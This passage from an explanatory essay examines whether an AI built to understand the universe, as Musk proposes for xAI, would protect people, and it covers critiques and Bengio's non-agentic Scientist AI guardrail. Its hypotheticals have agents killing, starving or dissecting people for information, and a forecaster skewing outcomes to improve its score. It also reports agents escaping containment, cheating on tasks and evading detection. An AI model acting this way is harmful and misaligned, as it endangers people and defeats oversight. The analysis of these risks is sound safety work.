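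Taylor compares this to logical induction, whose probabilities for undecided statements become more consistent over time but can settle on different numbers in different versions. She expects goals to change with reflection in a similar way, without all converging on one. Her arguments are informal, and a defender of Bostrom could reply that they show some combinations of goals and intelligence to be unlikely, not impossible.

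If Taylor is right, a goal stated in everyday terms is less stable than one stated in mathematics. Information gain over a fixed set of hypotheses keeps the same definition however much the agent learns. But if a better theory of physics turned out to have no exact concept of cause, an agent told to find out what causes what would have to decide what that instruction meant.

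## Would an agent that wants to understand the universe protect people?

An agent that wants data, computers and control will eventually have to deal with people, who occupy land, use energy and might switch the agent off. But it could also study them, and Elon Musk has argued since he founded xAI that their value as a subject of study would protect them.

### More interesting than Mars

In a July 2023 talk, Elon Musk called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind to build (Shin 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He argued that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together.

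Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes two reasons Musk gave for preferring a maximally curious AI to one programmed with morality. The first is that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. The second is that a machine that has learned good behavior has also learned its opposite, so it might flip. Alexander doubts that such flips are common. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when he asked it to say good things about Hitler, it refused. He adds that if flips did happen, a maximally curious AI could also flip, into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

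Results about information-seeking agents make the argument stronger than Musk's version. Such an agent avoids ending its chances to learn, and if people died out, it could never again get answers that only living people could give. People also keep making new things to study, as Kaarel says of physicists and their lasers. Leaving people alone would take few resources, since Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. If an agent used all the rest to search for short descriptions of its data, adding Earth's share would lengthen the programs it could try by less than a billionth of a bit.

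In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on February 5, 2026, Musk made a similar argument that eliminating humanity would gain an AI very few extra robots, all alike, and lose the information associated with humanity, including how people might evolve. He also tried to derive the protection of people from xAI's mission to understand the universe. Only a mind that exists can understand the universe, he reasoned, so an AI with that goal would want intelligence to spread and last. If it was curious about everything, it would also want to see where humanity goes. He described these outcomes as probabilities, not certainties.

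Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge. According to a transcript by Cockatoo, he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that it would be vain to think he could control a machine vastly smarter than himself, and that being maximally truth-seeking was the most important thing for AI safety. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of the same interview, reports that he expects people to have lost control within ten years. In October, on a podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he said people would likely be in a position like that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom we watch from a distance and mostly leave alone. An edited Chinese translation of the podcast appears in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

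### Whose understanding?

Musk's spoken argument concerns an AI that itself wants to understand, but his company's prospectus describes something more modest. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, presents Grok, xAI's language model, as a truth-seeking system that serves Musk's mission of enabling humanity to understand the universe. It defines truth seeking as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality, based on evidence, logic, data and first principles. This definition sets a standard for answering questions well, but it doesn't give Grok anything to maximize. As a sign of progress, the company cites Grok's score on a test of science questions written by experts.

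Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, explains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the goal of understanding the universe requires humans if they must be the ones who understand it, but not if any mind's understanding counts.

Even an agent that maximizes human understanding might not protect everyone. Suppose its score is the average understanding of living people, and one physicist scores 90 out of 100 while her seven neighbors score 20 each. The average for these eight people is 28.75, and the agent could raise it to 90 by killing the neighbors. If the score is the total instead, the agent wants as many students as possible, but it has no reason to let them do anything except study.

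### A better use for the same atoms

When Patel asked whether people were really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk replied that they were more interesting than rocks. Patel answered that they might be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Mowshowitz likewise objects that a maximizing agent compares people with the best alternative, and rocks are a trivial alternative. If identical robots are dull, the agent can make varied ones. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find a planet of intelligent lizards more interesting.

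Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticize Musk's plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

The strength of this argument depends on what else the agent could do with the resources people use. If it had the rest of the Sun's output, it might gain almost nothing by taking Earth's sunlight too. But an agent that hasn't yet left Earth has no other supply of energy and materials, and it shares the planet with the only beings likely to switch it off. Most writers on instrumental convergence worry about this early period. Later, the agent would still need a reason to give up even a small amount of energy. If it can learn nothing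 more from people, but can learn something by using the one two-billionth of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, it will take that sunlight.

Musk's argument therefore needs people to go on teaching the agent something that it couldn't learn better from another use of the same resources.

### After the agent has a model of people

Suppose the agent seeks information, and its hypotheses about people concern only general patterns, such as how often bakers choose rye flour over wheat in wet weather. Each of these rates is like a lever's rate of green flashes. After *n* observations, the next one provides about 0.72/*n* bits on average. If the agent's model of humanity contains a trillion such rates and it has observed each a billion times, it would gain about 720 bits by observing each once more. It could gain about as much from one more round of observations of a beetle species with 10,000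 unknown rates, each observed only ten times.

The gain from watching people never quite reaches zero, so an agent with nothing better to do would keep watching them, just as it would keep flipping a coin. If it had to choose between studying people and studying a new beetle, it might choose the beetle. As a human precedent, Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew.

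The designer could also make the agent's hypotheses cover particular facts, such as what a baker does tomorrow. People would then always provide new information, but so would a pair of dice. Someone talking conveys around 40 bits per second, while an electronic noise source can easily produce a hundred million. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have this sort of flaw, giving something that people would find very boring a higher score than anything they care about.

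Musk could reply that people aren't a source of noise, because the songs, theorems and slang they invent have patterns an observer can learn. Compression progress is the measure that suits this reply best, since an agent makes no progress on static or on patterns it already knows. An agent that seeks it has a reason to keep a civilization that is still producing patterns it hasn't found. But if the agent finds patterns faster than people invent them, it soon has to wait for more, and it could do better by building something more inventive.

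Logical depth and sophistication measure structure directly, and human civilization presumably has plenty of it. But both are properties of a string of data, so a complete recording has as much depth as the events it records. As Musk points out, a recording would not show how people might develop in the future, but the agent could simulate that. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they are inconvenient, and learn the general principles of intelligent life from simulations, most of them crude. It wouldn't matter to the agent whether the simulated people were conscious.

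If an agent's score depends on accurate answers about people, it may score best when there are no people. Suppose it must give the probability that each of 8 billion people will be alive in a year. If 0.8% of them die each year and it can't tell which, its expected Brier penalty is 8 billion × 0.008 × 0.992, or about 63 million. If it kills everyone first, the penalty is zero. Mowshowitz makes this point about Musk's example, "where will humanity go?", which is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander describes an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and could be sure of them if it emptied the solar system. He also describes an AI that is curious only about things that already exist, so it forbids people to have children because they would complicate what it is studying.

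None of these measures gives any credit for a system's being alive.

| What the agent maximizes | When people are worth keeping | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Information about general patterns | Until other subjects would teach it more | Anything it has studied less |
| Information about particular facts | Indefinitely | Dice or electronic noise |
| Compression progress | While they produce patterns it hasn't found | A more inventive machine |
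| Depth or sophistication of its records | Until it has recorded them | The recording |
| Accuracy on a list of questions about people | Perhaps never | An empty planet |

### A control group

Even while people are worth studying, the agent may not need them to be well. Suppose it wants to know how hunger affects memory and has 1,000 people to test. The variance of its estimate is proportional to 1/999 + 1/1, or about 1, if it feeds 999 people and starves one, but to 1/500 + 1/500, or 0.004, if it feeds 500 and starves 500. An agent that values only information will starve half. Alexander similarly imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group.

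Some questions require people to be free. The agent can't find out how societies develop without interference if it interferes with all of them, so it might set up something like Musk's nature reserve. But it would have a similar reason to set up other reserves where life was miserable. Chimpanzees have lived in laboratories as well as in reserves. The US National Institutes of Health supported invasive experiments on them until 2015 and stopped partly on ethical grounds, which wouldn't matter to an agent that wanted only knowledge.

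The agent might also study people in a way that kills them, though a patient agent would leave this until late, like the unknown door in the lever room. Suppose dissecting everyone would teach it 40 bits at once but end its research on living people, and that it values what it learns each year 1% less than what it learned the year before. If watching people teaches it 0.5 bits a year, watching is worth 50 bits in total, so the agent keeps watching. If the rate falls permanently to 0.3 bits a year, watching is worth only 30 bits, so the agent dissects everyone.

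An agent that studies people therefore needs only some of them to be well, only some of the time, and only for some questions. A designer who wants more than that can make people's welfare part of the goal, and Musk seems to want this. He told *The Economist* that an AI should care about humanity and want people to be happy and prosper, and he told Patel that he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness. But these goals would be additions to understanding, and they would bring back the question of whose morality to use, which building a curious AI was supposed to avoid.

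### Training an AI to seek the truth

Musk's argument also requires that developers can give a machine the goal he has in mind. Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares all say nobody knows how to do this. Developers reward some of an AI's behaviors and penalize others, but many goals can produce the same behavior in training. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. It could have the kind of curiosity Musk intends, or a goal that will eventually lead it to empty the solar system.

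Musk answered that reality is the best verifier, because a rocket designed by an AI with false beliefs will blow up. Patel objected that an AI could be right about physics while lying to people about what it had done. He also pointed out that scientists who served the Nazi and Soviet governments had made real discoveries, so seeking the truth about physics doesn't make someone safe to empower. Musk replied that people already fool one another constantly, and that most of those physicists couldn't escape the system they were in. He agreed that developers need good ways to look inside an AI, and wants something like a programmer's debugger that would trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to its source in the training.

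xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations on X, Musk's social network. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a failure of the plan for the most basic reason they had given, that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. They report that Musk had tried without success to fix Grok through its system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before the user's message. He blamed the underlying model, proposed training new versions on cleaned-up data, and called Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated."

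xAI's apology gave a narrower explanation. It blamed an update to code outside the language model, which for 16 hours had made Grok prone to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

On either account, a system that xAI called truth-seeking repeated what people around it were saying. The incident is good evidence that telling a system to seek the truth doesn't make it do so, and some evidence that xAI's training hadn't made Grok do so either. It is weaker evidence about what training could achieve, because the failure followed a change in instructions and code, and because xAI wanted other things from Grok besides truth. According to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*, SpaceX has since warned investors about the risks of Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode, a combative personality setting.

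The incident is also weak evidence of how an agent that really wanted the truth would treat people. Such an agent wouldn't adopt a user's view to please them, or believe an accusation without evidence. It might deceive people if that helped it learn, but Grok learned nothing by calling itself MechaHitler. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise treat the danger from such an agent as separate from the problem of training one.

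Because of the problem of training, Alexander argues that it is safer to build an AI that follows orders. Its owner can order it to be curious and, when it starts to vivisect people, order it to stop. If curiosity is the AI's only goal, a mistake about what counts as curiosity may be permanent. He thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but can't be the whole plan for keeping one safe.

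### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, would keep the understanding and remove the agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and several colleagues, including the Michael Cohen who worked on BoMAI, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions, but has no goals of its own in the world. It has two parts:

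1. *A world model* proposes theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability.
2. *An inference machine* answers questions by averaging over those theories.

In the lever room, after one green flash from the left lever, the Scientist AI's world model would assign a probability of 0.8 to hypothesis A and 0.2 to the alternative. Its inference machine would then calculate the chance of green on another left pull as 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The Scientist AI would stop there, while an information-seeking agent would make the same calculation and then pull the lever.

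Language models learn largely by imitating what people write, including their lies and their wishes. The Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as something to explain. If people claim on a thousand web pages that a medicine works, its theories have to explain why those pages exist. The medicine may work, or its maker may have paid for the pages. The system could learn from people's statements without adopting them, which Grok failed to do.

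Bengio and colleagues hope that the system will speed up research and serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. The estimate depends on how the guardrail handles uncertainty about theories. Suppose the most likely theory, with a probability of 0.9, gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, while a rival theory, with a probability of 0.1, gives it a 30% chance. If the limit is 1%, a guardrail that used only the most likely theory would allow the action, while one that averaged over both theories, weighted by their probabilities, would estimate the risk at 3.1% and block it.

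Such a system doesn't act, so it can't shuffle cards, pave parks or starve a control group to improve its score, but its answers can still affect the world. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 5%, but a forecast of 99% would start a panic that raised the chance to 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. A system that chose its forecasts to minimize the penalty would publish the second, and the bank would almost certainly fail. Bengio and colleagues want the system to answer as if its answers had no influence, which here means estimating the bank's chance of failing if nobody saw the forecast.

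Another objection predates the proposal. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only give advice will lose out to agents, because companies will pay more for a machine that does the work and because an agent can learn faster by choosing what to try. In the lever room, a system that received records of only the right lever would never learn whether A or B was true. People could ask it which experiment would teach them most and then run the experiment themselves, but this is slower, and the answer might still be to starve half the subjects, so they would have to ask about harm as well. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having a simple program carry out the answers.

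Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about training apply here too. If developers can't reliably give a trained system the goal they choose, they may not be able to keep unwanted goals out of it either. Training a system only to predict is less likely to give it goals than training it to get things done. But the system must still model people who have goals, and nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to be sure that it has no goals of its own.

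In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system with $40 million from philanthropists. The need for a guardrail has since become more obvious. His September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them.

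Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would watch other models, judge their actions and block some of them. A safety case is an organized argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. LawZero's can establish that a design is safe if certain assumptions hold, but developers must still show that the network they train satisfies them. In November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the honest AI as something researchers in Montreal were still building.
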